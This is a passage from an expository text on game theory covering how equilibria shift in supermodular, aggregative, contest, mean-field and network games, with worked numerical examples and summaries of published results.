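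A rise in t can also create a better equilibrium that nobody moves to. In the search model with eleven traders, the only equilibrium has no search when the chance of finding a partner, α, is 0.05. When α rises to 0.06, there are also equilibria with efforts of 0.2 and 0.4, but if nobody was searching before, nobody has a reason to start.

### Comparing whole sets of equilibria

Because the largest and smallest equilibria both rise, the whole set of equilibria rises in the weak set order. This means that each old equilibrium has a new one at least as high (the new largest), and each new equilibrium has an old one at least as low (the old smallest). In the effort game, the set {0.0606, 0.395, 1} at t = 0.05 is higher in this order than {0, 0.5, 1} at t = 0.

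The same comparison fails in the strong set order, which Topkis's theorem uses for a single player's best responses. That order would require the larger of 0.5 and 0.395 to be an equilibrium at t = 0.05, and it isn't. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics*, an earlier version of their paper on choices without lattices, see no obvious way to restore the strong order by strengthening complementarity, apart from assuming that the equilibrium is unique.

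The 2026 version by Che and colleagues shows that the set of equilibria still rises in the weak set order if we replace supermodularity and increasing differences with quasi-supermodularity and single crossing. Single crossing must hold between a player's own action and the others' actions, and between that action and the parameter. The multiplier formula still applies when best responses are smooth, since it depends only on their slopes.

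However, the ordinal conditions have to hold at every value of the parameter, and a policy change can break them, as the tax in the earlier example did by destroying single crossing. Removing that tax makes the higher action more attractive, but the game has no complementarity while the tax is in place, so we can't use the result to compare the game with and without it.

For supermodular games, Che and colleagues show that the set of mixed equilibria rises in the weak set order too, even if payoffs are discontinuous. For a broad class of games, they prove a similar result about perfect equilibria, which are limits of equilibria in games where every player must play every action with some small probability.

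In some games only half of the single-crossing condition holds. Suppose two firms sell identical products, buyers all go to the cheaper one, and firm 1's unit cost is 3. If firm 2 charges 2, firm 1 sells nothing at either 5 or 10, so raising its price from 5 to 10 doesn't change its profit. If firm 2 charges 8, firm 1 makes a profit at 5 but sells nothing at 10, so the same increase lowers its profit. This violates single crossing because a gain of zero has become a loss. The half that still holds is that a positive gain never becomes a loss. Che and colleagues prove that this half is enough for a smallest equilibrium to exist, and for it not to fall when costs rise or demand becomes less elastic.

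## What changes when players affect one another through a total or an average?

The results on how equilibria move rely on some form of complementarity. Three Cournot firms don't have it, and reversing the order of their outputs can't create it. But each firm cares only about its rivals' total output, which often lets us predict, without complementarity, which way the equilibrium will move.

### Working backwards from the total

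A game is aggregative if each player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and one summary of everyone's actions, such as the total or the average. If s is the player's action and Q is the total, the payoff is Π(s, Q). The effort game is aggregative because a player who knows their own effort and the group's total can work out the others' average. *Aggregate comparative statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013) gives a general theory of how equilibria move in such games. Its definition also covers other summaries, such as the product of everyone's actions, if rescaling each action turns the summary into a sum.

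Reinhard Selten made the first systematic study of these games in 1970. His method starts from a value Q of the total and finds each player's backward replies to Q. A backward reply is an action s that is a best response when the others' actions add up to Q − s. If backward replies to Q, one for each player, add up to Q, they form an equilibrium.

Suppose three firms make the same product at a cost of 2 a unit, and the price is 10 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm that makes s units earns a profit of s(10 − Q) − 2s. Making one more unit adds a sale but lowers the price of the firm's other units, so the marginal profit is 8 − Q − s. This is zero at s = 8 − Q, which is the firm's backward reply. The three replies add up to Q when 3(8 − Q) = Q, so Q = 6 and each firm makes 2 units.

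If firm 1's cost falls to 1, its backward reply becomes 9 − Q, and the condition becomes (9 − Q) + 2(8 − Q) = Q. The total is then 6.25, with firm 1 producing 2.75 and the other two producing 1.75 each. We solve only one equation, however many firms there are and however much their costs differ.

The backward reply falls by 1 when the total rises by 1, although a firm's best response falls by ½ when its rivals make one more unit. The two slopes are consistent because the total can rise by 1 while the firm makes 1 less only if its rivals make 2 more.

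Selten proved that a player has only one backward reply to each total if the slope of their best response is always above −1. This can fail when the slope is exactly −1. Suppose each player wants a shared fund to reach 5 and contributes whatever is still missing after the others have contributed. Every contribution from 0 to 5 is then a backward reply to a total of 5, and there is no backward reply to a lower total.

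### The test for complementarity

Raising s changes a player's payoff directly, and it also raises Q by the same amount. The marginal payoff is therefore Π₁ + Π₂, where Π₁ is the derivative in s with Q held fixed and Π₂ is the derivative in Q with s held fixed. When another player does more, only Q changes, so the marginal payoff changes at the rate

Π₁₂ + Π₂₂.

With one-dimensional actions, the game has complementarity if the cross-partial derivative of every player's payoff, taken with respect to their own action and any other player's action, is at least 0 everywhere. It has substitutes if this derivative is at most 0 everywhere for every player.

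Π₁₂ alone does not show whether actions are complements. It measures whether the payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and the total, whereas complementarity depends on Π₁₂ + Π₂₂. Acemoglu and Jensen point out that neither condition implies the other. With the payoff sQ − Q², for example, Π₁₂ = 1 but Π₂₂ = −2, so the sum is −1 and the actions are substitutes. If y is the others' total, then Q = s + y and the payoff simplifies to −sy − y². Each unit the player adds lowers their payoff by y, so they have less reason to act when the others do more. With the payoff Q² − sQ, which simplifies to sy + y², the signs are reversed, and the actions are complements even though Π₁₂ = −1.

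The effort game also fails the shortcut at some effort levels. Suppose one of five players chooses effort 0.5 and the others average 0.1. If we write that player's payoff in terms of own effort and the group's total, Π₁₂ is about −0.015 and Π₂₂ is 0.15. Their sum, 0.135, is the cross-derivative 6m(1 − m)/4 we found earlier.

### When actions are substitutes

Acemoglu and Jensen's first four theorems cover aggregative games with strategic substitutes. Like the results for complements, they need no smooth or single-peaked payoffs.

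Theorem 1 guarantees that an equilibrium exists and that there are a smallest and a largest equilibrium total. Substitutes alone don't guarantee an equilibrium, and Neary's game with three players in a circle has none. In that game, the previous player's action affects each player twice as much as the next player's does. Because each player weights the other two differently, no single total can summarize everyone's actions.

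By Theorem 2, a change that enters every payoff in the same way as extra activity by others lowers the smallest and largest equilibrium totals. For example, if demand falls so that the price becomes 9 − Q, the three firms with costs of 2 are affected as if an outsider sold one unit. Each firm's backward reply becomes 7 − Q, and their total falls from 6 to 5.25.

Theorem 3 applies this to the entry of a new firm. The new firm's output affects the existing firms as an outsider's would, so their combined output falls. When a fourth firm with a cost of 2 enters, each firm produces 1.6, and the original three together produce 4.8 instead of 6.

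Theorem 4 is the counterpart of the comparative-statics theorem for complements. A favourable shock to one player raises that player's smallest and largest equilibrium actions and lowers the corresponding totals of the other players' actions. The proof treats the other players as a single opponent.

1. Hold firm 1's output fixed at a. The other firms then play an aggregative game of substitutes among themselves, in which a acts like an outsider's output.
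2. By Theorem 2, their smallest and largest equilibrium totals fall as a rises. In the example, their total is 2(8 − a)/3.
3. Firm 1's best response also falls as the others' total rises. This leaves two quantities that are substitutes for each other, so reversing the order of one makes them complements, as in a duopoly.
4. A lower cost raises firm 1's best response, so its equilibrium output rises and the others' total falls.

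Theorem 4 covers a shock to only one player. If firm 1's cost falls from 2 to 1.9 while its rivals' costs fall from 2 to 1, firm 1's output drops from 2 to about 1.58, because its rivals' expansion outweighs the effect of its own small cost reduction.

If each player loses when the others do more and the shock directly benefits the player it affects, that player ends up better off and at least one other player ends up worse off. In the Cournot example, profit equals output squared, so when firm 1's cost falls to 1, its profit rises from 4 to about 7.6 and each rival's falls from 4 to about 3.1.

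### When the overall total rises too

In the three-firm example, firm 1 expands by more than its rivals contract, so the total rises. Theorem 4 does not guarantee such a rise. Suppose there are only two firms, the price is still 10 − Q, and firm 2 pays 2 per unit plus a fixed cost of 6 if it produces anything.

| Firm 1's unit cost | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
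| 4 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Each row shows the only equilibrium at that cost. When firm 1's cost falls, firm 2 can no longer cover its fixed cost and leaves the market, so total output falls and buyers pay more.

Theorems 5 to 9 concern what Acemoglu and Jensen call nice aggregative games, in which actions are continuous, payoffs are smooth, and any action at which a player's marginal payoff is zero is a best response. A further condition applies to actions at the ends of the range. Nice aggregative games have an equilibrium, and a smallest and a largest equilibrium total (Theorem 5).

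The other results need a condition called local solvability. Wherever the marginal payoff, written as a function of s and Q, is zero, its slope in s with Q held fixed must be non-zero. This ensures that a backward reply moves continuously with the total, at least nearby. For actions that are single numbers, a stronger version requires the slope to be negative, which makes the condition on the ends of the range unnecessary. In the three-firm example, the marginal profit is 8 − Q − s, so the slope is −1. In general, the slope is negative for Cournot firms if demand slopes down and costs are convex, meaning that each extra unit costs at least as much to make as the last. The firm with a fixed cost does not have smooth payoffs. At any total between 4 and about 5.5, it has two backward replies, one where it produces and one where it stays out.

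In nice games with local solvability:

- Theorem 6 says that a favourable shock to any number of players raises the smallest and largest equilibrium totals.
- Theorem 7 says that the entry of another player also raises them.
- Theorem 8 gives the effect on individuals. A player whom the shock does not touch directly moves along their backward reply as the total rises.

In the three-firm example, the total rises by 0.25 and the slope of the backward reply is −1, so each rival makes 0.25 less. Firm 1's backward reply shifts up by 1, and the rise in the total lowers it by 0.25, so firm 1 makes 0.75 more.

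Theorem 9 replaces local solvability with the requirement that, with the total held fixed, a player's marginal payoff never rises with their own action. This must hold everywhere, not only where the marginal payoff is zero.

None of these results requires the actions to be substitutes or complements. In the effort game with five players, the slope in own effort at a fixed total is −1 − 6m(1 − m)/4. This is always negative, because when one player's effort rises and the total stays fixed, the other players must be doing less.

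Contributions to a public good illustrate how the two sets of theorems differ. People divide their income between private consumption and contributions to a good that everyone uses. If they consume more privately as they get richer, their contributions are substitutes. If they also want more of the public good as they get richer, the stronger version of local solvability holds.

Suppose three people each have an income of 4, and each one's payoff is log c + log G, where c is private consumption and G is the total amount of the public good. Each person sets c = G and so contributes 4 − G. Without government provision, G is 3 and each person contributes 1. If the government provides one unit from outside funds, total private contributions fall by 0.75, as Theorem 2 predicts, and G rises only to 3.25.

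### Contests, where best responses rise and then fall

In a contest, players spend effort to win a prize. In the simplest version, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, a player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If the prize is worth V to a player who spends s while the rivals spend y, the player's payoff is

Vs/(s + y) − s.

If a player spends s and the rivals spend y in total, the player's best response is √(Vy) − y, as long as this is positive. When V = 16, the best response is 3 if y = 1, 4 if y = 4, 3 if y = 9 and 0 if y = 16. The cross-derivative of the payoff, V(s − y)/(s + y)³, is positive when the player spends more than the rivals and negative when the player spends less. More spending by the rivals therefore encourages the favourite to spend more and the underdog to spend less.

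This pattern also appears beyond Tullock's formula. Gama and Rietzke (2019), in *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies*, explain why no smooth contest between two players with equal abilities can have complementarity throughout. The players' chances of winning add up to 1, so whenever efforts are complements for one player, meaning that the rival's effort raises that player's marginal chance of winning, they are substitutes for the rival.

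Acemoglu and Jensen's theorems for nice games still apply, because they don't require best responses to move in only one direction. In Tullock's contest, a player who values the prize at V has the backward reply Q − Q²/V, which is the player's best effort when all efforts, including their own, add up to Q. With two players who value the prize at V₁ and V₂, total effort in equilibrium is V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂).

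| Ann's prize | Bo's prize | Ann's effort | Bo's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 16 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

When Ann's prize doubles, Bo becomes the underdog and works less, but total effort rises. When Bo's prize then doubles too, Ann works harder, although her own prize hasn't changed, and the total rises again. In contests like this with any number of players, Acemoglu and Jensen show that a player not directly affected by the shock works more if they account for at least half of the total effort, and less otherwise. For more general contests, the theorems apply if each player's cost function is at least as curved as the function that turns their effort into a chance of winning.

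Gama and Rietzke study contests between identical players without assuming smooth costs. They divide the possible efforts into those that give a player more than an even chance of winning and those that give less, and apply Topkis's theorem to each region. Because they allow for a small chance that nobody wins, each player's chance is below one half in any symmetric equilibrium. Only the second region then matters, and there a player's best response falls as rivals' total effort rises. A falling best response can cross the rising line of equal efforts at most once, so there is at most one symmetric equilibrium. A larger prize never lowers anyone's equilibrium effort, and adding players never raises it.

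However, a larger prize can make every player worse off. In one of Gama and Rietzke's examples, two players compete for a prize, and each additional unit of effort costs less than the last. When the prize rises from 4 to 8, each player's effort rises from 1 to 8 and its cost from 1 to 4. Each still has an even chance of winning, so each player's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.

In Tullock's contest, the leader's extra effort always discourages the player who is behind. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, build a two-player contest where it can do either. If the players spend x and y, the first player's chance of winning is

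½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Its cross-derivative is 2a(x − y). When a is positive, the leader's effort makes the other player's effort less effective, which Sorokin and Matros call suppression. When a is negative, it makes the other's effort more effective, which they call empowerment. Two firms racing for a patent could be in either situation. With strong patent protection, extra research by the leader leaves less for the follower to gain. If discoveries leak out easily, the follower can build on them.

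The sign of a also affects what an organizer who wants more effort should do. Sorokin and Matros find that uncertain costs of effort lower effort under suppression and raise it under empowerment. The organizer should reveal nothing about players' costs under suppression and everything under empowerment. These results need qualification when suppression is strong, because some players may then drop out.

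### Games with very many players

When Q is the average of n players' actions instead of their total, a player who raises s by 1 raises Q by 1/n. The test for complementarity then becomes Π₁₂ + Π₂₂/n ≥ 0. With the payoff sQ − Q², the left side is 1 − 2/n, so the actions are complements with three or more players, although they are substitutes for any number of players when Q is the total.

As n grows, the second term goes to zero. Economists often model a large population as a continuum, in which each player is too small to change the average. Players then choose s while taking Q as given, so only Π₁₂ matters.

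Acemoglu and Jensen (2010), in *Robust comparative statics in large static games*, show that predictions are easier to make in such games. A shock is positive if it raises every player's best response, or leaves it the same, at each fixed value of Q. Such a shock raises the smallest and largest equilibrium values of Q, whether the actions are complements, substitutes or neither.

Let G(Q) be the average of the players' best responses when they expect the average to be Q. An equilibrium is a value of Q at which G(Q) = Q. Suppose Q runs from 0 to 1 and G is continuous.

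1. To the left of the smallest equilibrium, the graph of G is above the diagonal. A positive shock moves it up, so no equilibrium can appear there, and the smallest equilibrium can't fall.
2. At the old largest equilibrium, the graph is now on or above the diagonal. At Q = 1 it can't be above it. So it meets the diagonal somewhere between the two, and the largest equilibrium can't fall either.

Tarski's theorem requires a function that never falls, but this argument works even if G rises and falls, as long as G is continuous.

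Averaging over a continuum of players can also produce an equilibrium when each player's best response jumps down, a kind of jump that can leave a function without a fixed point. Suppose that each person goes to a beach if fewer than 60% of the others go, and stays away if more do. At exactly 60% everyone is indifferent, so it is an equilibrium for 60% to go and 40% to stay away. If the beach improves and people tolerate a crowd of 70%, attendance rises to 70%, although each person's visit still discourages the others.

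In a large but finite game, each player does affect the average slightly. Acemoglu and Jensen's 2010 results then describe approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing their action. For example, suppose the price is 10 minus the average output, and producing s units costs a firm s²/2. Firms that ignore their effect on the price each produce 5 units and earn 12.5. A firm that took account of its effect could gain about 0.10 by producing less if there were ten firms, but only about 0.001 if there were a hundred.

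### Shocks that help some players and hurt others

Many policies can't raise everyone's best response. Camacho, Kamihigashi and Sağlam (2018), in *Robust comparative statics for non-monotone shocks in large aggregative games*, show that the smallest and largest equilibrium totals still rise if the players' combined response rises at each fixed value of the total, even if some players respond by doing less. The same proof works because it uses only the graph of G.

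One example is a government that redistributes income among people who choose how much to work. A person who works x at wage w and has other income e consumes wx + e. If their payoff is log(wx + e) − x, their best choice is to work 1 − e/w, or not at all if e is above w.

If everyone has other income of 8 and the wage is 10, each person works 0.2. Suppose the government takes 4 from half of the people and gives it to the others. Those left with 4 now want to work 0.6. Those with 12 stop working, which reduces their work by only 0.2, so average work at this wage rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If employers want 1 − 0.08w of labour per person at wage w, the wage has to fall to about 9.02 in the new equilibrium, where average work is about 0.28. There is no complementarity here, since more work by others lowers the wage and makes work less attractive.

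Camacho and colleagues give two general conditions for such a result when players differ only in a parameter, such as income. If the best response rises with the parameter, a shift in the distribution towards higher values is enough, even if some individuals move down. If the best response is convex in the parameter, as work is in income, a wider spread of values around the same average is enough.

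Suppose that, in the effort game, a very large workshop has complementarity of strength 0.8 and every member has a private benefit t of 0.1. The average effort m is then 0.146 in the smallest equilibrium and 0.854 in the largest. If a reorganization lowers t to 0.05 for half of the members and raises it to 0.17 for the rest, the average t rises by 0.01. Nobody's best response reaches the limit of 1, so the average response also rises by 0.01 at every m.

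| Equilibrium | Average before | Average after | Members who lost | Members who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.146 | 0.175 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| Largest | 0.854 | 0.876 | 0.816 | 0.936 |

The last two columns show efforts after the change. In both equilibria, the members who lost from the change work less than before, even though their colleagues' average effort has risen.

### Populations that change over time

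The same reasoning applies to some games that last many periods. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2025) studies firms that invest in capacity, which may grow if they invest and may shrink through wear. A firm with capacity x earns x(α − γm) per period before investment costs, where m is average production. To find a steady state, we fix m, work out each firm's best investment plan, and find the long-run distribution of capacities that results. Average production under that distribution is F(m), and m is an equilibrium if F(m) = m.

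If F is continuous and a change raises the long-run capacities at each fixed m, then the lowest and highest equilibrium averages rise, whether F rises or falls with m. Light shows that both averages rise with α, the strength of demand, and with the firms' patience, and fall with γ, the effect of total production on the price. The result assumes that there is only one best plan and one long-run distribution for each m.

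Repeated responses may fail to find such an equilibrium. In one of Light's examples with two states, if 30% of the population starts in the first state, the share there alternates between 30% and 70% each period. But since the players interact through one number, m, repeatedly halving the range of its possible values works. Light adds a small term to the payoffs so that the best plans change smoothly with m.

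In other mean-field games, which model interaction among very many players over time, players respond to the whole distribution of the others' positions. Graphing a single number and showing that the curve crosses the diagonal then can't prove that an equilibrium exists, but complementarity can be used instead. *Submodular Mean Field Games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) ranks one distribution above another if it puts more weight on high positions. In its games, players minimize costs that have the property corresponding to increasing differences in payoffs. Tarski's theorem then gives a smallest and a largest equilibrium, even if costs jump as the distribution changes. Repeated best responses lead to these two equilibria.

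Cosso, D'Andolfi and Dumitrescu (2026), in *A new probabilistic approach for mean field games of optimal stopping*, extend this approach to games in which each player decides when to stop, as depositors do when withdrawing money from a bank. They let players randomize, because there may be no equilibrium in which everyone follows a definite rule. A strategy gives the probability that a player is still in the game at each moment. This probability starts at 1 and falls to 0. The player can put probability on stopping only at moments when stopping is worth as much as continuing. Under monotonicity conditions, there are a smallest and a largest equilibrium, and repeated calculation converges to each. If each player also has only one best response, the equilibria form a complete lattice.

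For games where players choose when to stop, *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) ranks equilibria by how early players stop and gives a method for approximating the earliest and latest equilibria. *Existence of Strong Randomized Equilibria in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) adds random events that affect all players at once. It uses Tarski's theorem to prove that equilibria exist, and compares equilibria under two sets of rewards.

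Each equilibrium of the limiting model, called a mean-field equilibrium, is an approximate equilibrium of the game with finitely many players, and the error vanishes as the number of players grows. But *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) notes that some mean-field equilibria are a poor guide to the finite game's exact equilibria.

The reverse can happen too. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) describes a game with a finite equilibrium that does not approach any equilibrium of the limiting model. Effectively, each player either stays put or moves left by a fixed distance, and moves only if the others' average final position is negative. For example, there could be 100 players, half starting at 3 and half at −1, with a distance of 2.

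- If everyone stays, the average is 1, so staying is best.
- If everyone moves, the average is −1, so moving is best.
- If only the players at 3 move, half end at 1 and half at −1, and the average is 0.

The third outcome is an equilibrium because players leave themselves out of the average. A player who ends at 1 faces an average of −1/99 among the others and wants to move, while a player who ends at −1 faces an average of 1/99 and wants to stay. In the limiting model, both would face an average of exactly 0 and want to stay. The example depends on choices that jump when the average passes 0. When the response is continuous, results by Daniel Lacker imply that the finite equilibria approach equilibria of the limiting model, in a weak sense that allows for some extra randomness.

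## Does it matter who affects whom?

When players respond to the total or average of what others do, it doesn't matter which of the others does more. But people often respond mainly to a few others, such as friends, neighbours or business partners. Economists model this as a game on a network, where a link joins two players who affect each other directly.

### The eigenvalue condition

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, study players who choose an effort of zero or more. In a simple case of their model, player i's payoff is

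axᵢ − xᵢ²/2 + δxᵢ × (the sum of i's neighbours' actions).

A player's best response is a plus δ times the sum of the neighbours' actions, where a is the positive action the player would choose alone and δ is the strength of each link.

Suppose there are four players and δ = 0.4. In a ring, each player has two neighbours, so if everyone chooses x, then x = a + 0.8x, and each player chooses 5a. In a star, one central player is linked to the other three, who have no other links. If the centre chooses c and the others choose y, then c = a + 1.2y and y = a + 0.4c, so the centre chooses about 4.2a and the others about 2.7a.

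If all four are linked, the equation is x = a + 1.2x, which has no positive solution. If players start at an action of a, they move to 2.2a, then 3.64a, then 5.37a, and their actions keep growing until they reach a cap. Without a cap, there is no equilibrium.

The difference between these cases comes from the network's largest eigenvalue, μ, which is a kind of average number of neighbours that counts well-connected players more heavily. In a connected network, μ is the only number for which every player can be given a positive weight so that the weights of each player's neighbours add up to μ times that player's own weight. In the ring, every player has weight 1 and the weights of each player's neighbours add up to 2, so μ = 2. In the star, the centre has weight √3 and the others have weight 1. The weights of the centre's neighbours add up to 3, which is √3 × √3, and each other player's only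 neighbour has weight √3, so μ = √3.

| Network of four players | Links | μ | δμ | Total action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 1.62 | 0.65 | 10.9a |
| Star | 3 | 1.73 | 0.69 | 12.3a |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 20a |
| Ring with one diagonal link | 5 | 2.56 | 1.02 | Grows to the cap |
| All linked | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | Grows to the cap |

If δμ is below 1, there is only one equilibrium. To prove this, take any two equilibria and let dᵢ be the absolute difference between player i's actions in them.

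1. A player's best response changes by at most δ times the total change in the neighbours' actions. So dᵢ is at most δ times the sum of the neighbours' differences. Caps on actions can only make dᵢ smaller.
2. Multiply each player's inequality by that player's weight and add them up. On the right, each player's difference is multiplied by δ and by the weights of all their neighbours, which add up to μ times their own weight. So if D is the weighted sum of the differences, D ≤ δμD.
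3. If δμ is below 1, D must be zero, so the two equilibria are the same.

When everyone has the same number of neighbours, δμ is the slope of the best response to an equal rise in all the others' actions. The general uniqueness condition from earlier also requires this slope to be below 1.

The condition isn't necessary for uniqueness when actions have a cap. If all four players are linked, the cap is 1 and a is positive, the only equilibrium is everyone choosing 1. If each player instead has a private cost of 0.1 per unit, so that a = −0.1, the equilibria include everyone choosing 0, everyone choosing 0.5 and everyone choosing 1. *Equilibria and Systemic Risk in Saturated Networks* (2019) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for uniqueness in games with caps. These apply when δμ, or its equivalent when links differ in strength, is at most 1.

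Other models have similar conditions. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) studies people with different tastes choosing between separate options, and finds a unique, stable equilibrium if people have few ties or care little about one another's choices. *Graphon games* (2018) extends the eigenvalue condition to a continuum of players. *Strategic Repayment on Graphons* (2026) applies an eigenvalue condition to debtors who pay one another. If every debtor owes at least 10% of its debts to creditors who have no debts themselves, a missed payment can cause at most 90% as much in further missed payments, so the eigenvalue is at most 0.9. If debtors simply pay what they can, there is then only one possible pattern of payments.

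### Position in the network

We can also find the equilibrium by adding up rounds of responses. At first, everyone chooses a. In the next round, each player adds δa for each neighbour. In the round after, they add δ²a for each neighbour of a neighbour, counting themselves, and so on. Player i's equilibrium action is therefore a times a weighted count of the walks that start at i, where a walk of k steps has weight δᵏ. *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (Golub, 2018) presents the equilibrium this way. The weighted count is called Bonacich centrality, after the sociologist who proposed it as a measure of a person's position in a network.

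For the centre of the star, the count is 1 + 3δ + 3δ² + 9δ³ + …, which is about 4.2 when δ = 0.4. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) notes that longer walks matter more when links are stronger. The centre's direct links account for 88% of the increase in its action above a when δ = 0.1, but only 37% when δ = 0.4.

Ballester and colleagues' full model adds a substitution effect between every pair of players, linked or not. If each unit of total effort in the star lowers everyone's marginal payoff by 0.1, the centre's effort falls from 4.2a to 1.9a and the others' from 2.7a to 1.2a, but the ratio between them stays the same. The uniqueness condition doesn't change either, because it depends only on the local complementarities and on how fast a player's marginal payoff falls with their own effort.

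The most active player isn't always the one whose removal would reduce total effort most. In one of their examples, one player connects two groups of five, and the members of each group are all linked to one another. When δ = 0.2, the connecting player's effort is 8.33a, while each player directly linked to them chooses 9.17a. Yet removing the connecting player lowers total effort by 41.67a, compared with 40.33a for one of those direct neighbors. When δ = 0.1, removing a direct neighbor lowers total effort more.

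### What holds on any network

If actions have a cap, this game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium on every network, because each player's payoff has increasing differences in their own and their neighbours' actions. *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021) notes that the same is true of any game with strategic complements once its links are fixed. The largest and smallest equilibria never fall when a or δ rises.

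Adding a link can't lower equilibrium actions, since it adds δ times the new neighbour's action to a player's marginal payoff. For example, joining the two ends of the line makes a ring and raises total action from 10.9a to 20a. This result depends on players responding to the sum of their neighbours' actions. Suppose instead that a player joins a service when at least 40% of their neighbours have joined, and one of their two neighbours has. A new link to a non-member lowers the share from a half to a third, so the player leaves.

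### Near and distant effects of the same strength

To compare local and non-local effects, suppose that each of 1,001 players raises their action by 0.8 when all the others raise theirs by 1. In a ring, each of a player's two neighbours accounts for 0.4 of this. In a uniformly mixed population, each of the other 1,000 players accounts for 0.0008. In both networks, δμ is 0.8 and everyone chooses 5a in equilibrium.

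Now suppose one player's stand-alone action rises by 1.

| Change in action | Ring | Uniformly mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| The player affected | 1.67 | 1.003 |
| Each neighbour in the ring | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Two steps away | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Three steps away | 0.21 | 0.004 |
| Total over all players | 5 | 5 |

The total change is the same, but in the ring most of it occurs close to the player affected. Effects that fade gradually with distance also total 5, but they spread more widely than in the ring. Feedback is stronger if players respond to the whole population as well as to their neighbours. *Strategic Network Abandonment* (2025) proves that adding such a uniform effect raises the largest eigenvalue of any connected network. In the ring, if the best response also rises by 0.1 times the population's average action, each player chooses 10a instead of 5a.

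When responses aren't linear, local effects can create new equilibria. Take the effort game with t = 0 and two workshops of ten people. Each person responds to the average effort of their nine colleagues in their own workshop and one partner in the other. The smallest and largest equilibria are still 0 and 1, but there is also an equilibrium in which everyone in one workshop chooses about 0.06 and everyone in the other about 0.94. If all twenty responded to one another equally, they would all choose the same effort in any equilibrium.

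With five people in each workshop, a gap between the workshops' efforts can't sustain itself. Each person has four colleagues and one partner, so the averages that people in the two workshops face differ by only 60% of the gap. The slope of the best response is at most 1.5, so the efforts they choose would differ by at most 90% of the gap.

### Contagion

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asks when an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population. Suppose each player does the joint task from the first section with every neighbour and must choose the same effort with all of them. Matching gives a payoff of 0.4 on low effort and 0.6 on high, so high effort is a best response if at least 40% of a player's neighbours choose it.

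On a line, two adjacent players who choose high are enough for it to spread to everyone. Half of each one's neighbours choose high, so they don't switch back. The players on either side also have one neighbour who chooses high, so two more players switch in every round. With the same task payoffs in a uniformly mixed population of 1,001, two players who choose high would go back to low, because only one of the other thousand players chooses it. High can't last there unless about 400 players start with it.

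If the required share were 60%, high couldn't spread on the line either, because a player would switch only after both neighbours had switched. Morris defines the contagion threshold as the largest required share at which an action can spread.

| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line | 1/2 |
| Grid, four nearest neighbours | 1/4 |
| Grid, eight surrounding neighbours | 3/8 |
| Grid, everyone within three steps in each direction | 7/16 |
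| Line of regions of m people, each linked to everyone in their region and one person in each adjacent region | 1/(m + 1) |

No network has a threshold above ½. If the required share is above ½, each new adopter has more links to adopters than to non-adopters, so joining removes more links between the two groups than it creates. The number of these links starts out finite and falls by at least one with each new adopter, so the process must stop.

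An action also stops spreading when it reaches a cohesive group, whose members have most of their neighbours inside the group. If players adopt an action only when at least 40% of their neighbours do, it can't enter a group whose members each have more than 60% of their neighbours inside. Close-knit regions therefore have low thresholds. Morris shows that the threshold is close to ½ when the number of people within k steps of a player grows slowly with k and all distant players have roughly the same proportion of neighbours closer to the starting group. A few long-range links don't prevent this if most links are local.

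Cohesive groups also allow two conventions to exist side by side. In an example by Neary, six players are linked in the pairs 1–6, 2–3, 2–4, 2–6 and 4–5, and a player chooses high effort only if more than 60% of their neighbours do. In one equilibrium only players 2, 3, 4 and 5 choose high, and in another only 1, 2, 3 and 6 do. There are two other equilibria, one where everybody chooses low and one where everybody chooses high. These two would be the only equilibria if all six players were linked to one another.

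When influence fades with distance, the size of the starting group matters. Suppose people on an infinite line respond to everybody, but each further step reduces a person's influence by a fixed percentage. Someone at the edge of a long enough row of adopters receives nearly half of their total influence from adopters, however slowly influence fades. An action that needs a 40% share can therefore always spread, but it needs a larger starting group when influence fades more slowly.

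| Fall in influence per step | Share of influence from each nearest neighbour | Smallest row that can start the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 5% | 17 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 162 |

### When people differ

In the joint task, everyone needs the same share of neighbours before switching. In *Random utility coordination games on networks*, Pęski (2025) gives people different thresholds and simulates about 60,000 people, each with around 120 neighbours. Of these people, 30% always choose the high action, 30% always choose the low one, and the other 40% choose high if enough of their neighbours do. Pęski compares a random network with a "city", where people live on a grid and respond to everyone in the surrounding square.

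| Share of neighbours the flexible 40% need | Random network | City |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Equilibria with about 30% and about 70% choosing high | Mostly about 30% |
| 40% | Equilibria with about 30% and about 70% choosing high | About 70% |

Suppose 70% of people choose high in one district and 30% do in the district next to it. Someone on the border sees about 50% choosing high, which is enough if the requirement is 40% but not if it is 55%. High therefore spreads across the border in the first case and low in the second, until one outcome takes over. The random network has no districts, so it has no such borders.

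Pęski's proof uses a two-dimensional grid because a run of people who never switch can block the spread along a line, but on a grid the spread can go around them.

The network's shape affects which outcomes are possible, but only within limits that are the same for any shape. Pęski (2021) proves in *Fuzzy Conventions* that if each person has many neighbours, the share choosing high in any equilibrium almost certainly lies between, or close to, the smallest and largest equilibrium shares for a uniformly mixed population. A network of many separate, fully linked groups can have equilibria close to any share in this range, because some groups can be in the low equilibrium while others are in the high one.

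### What neighbours know about each other

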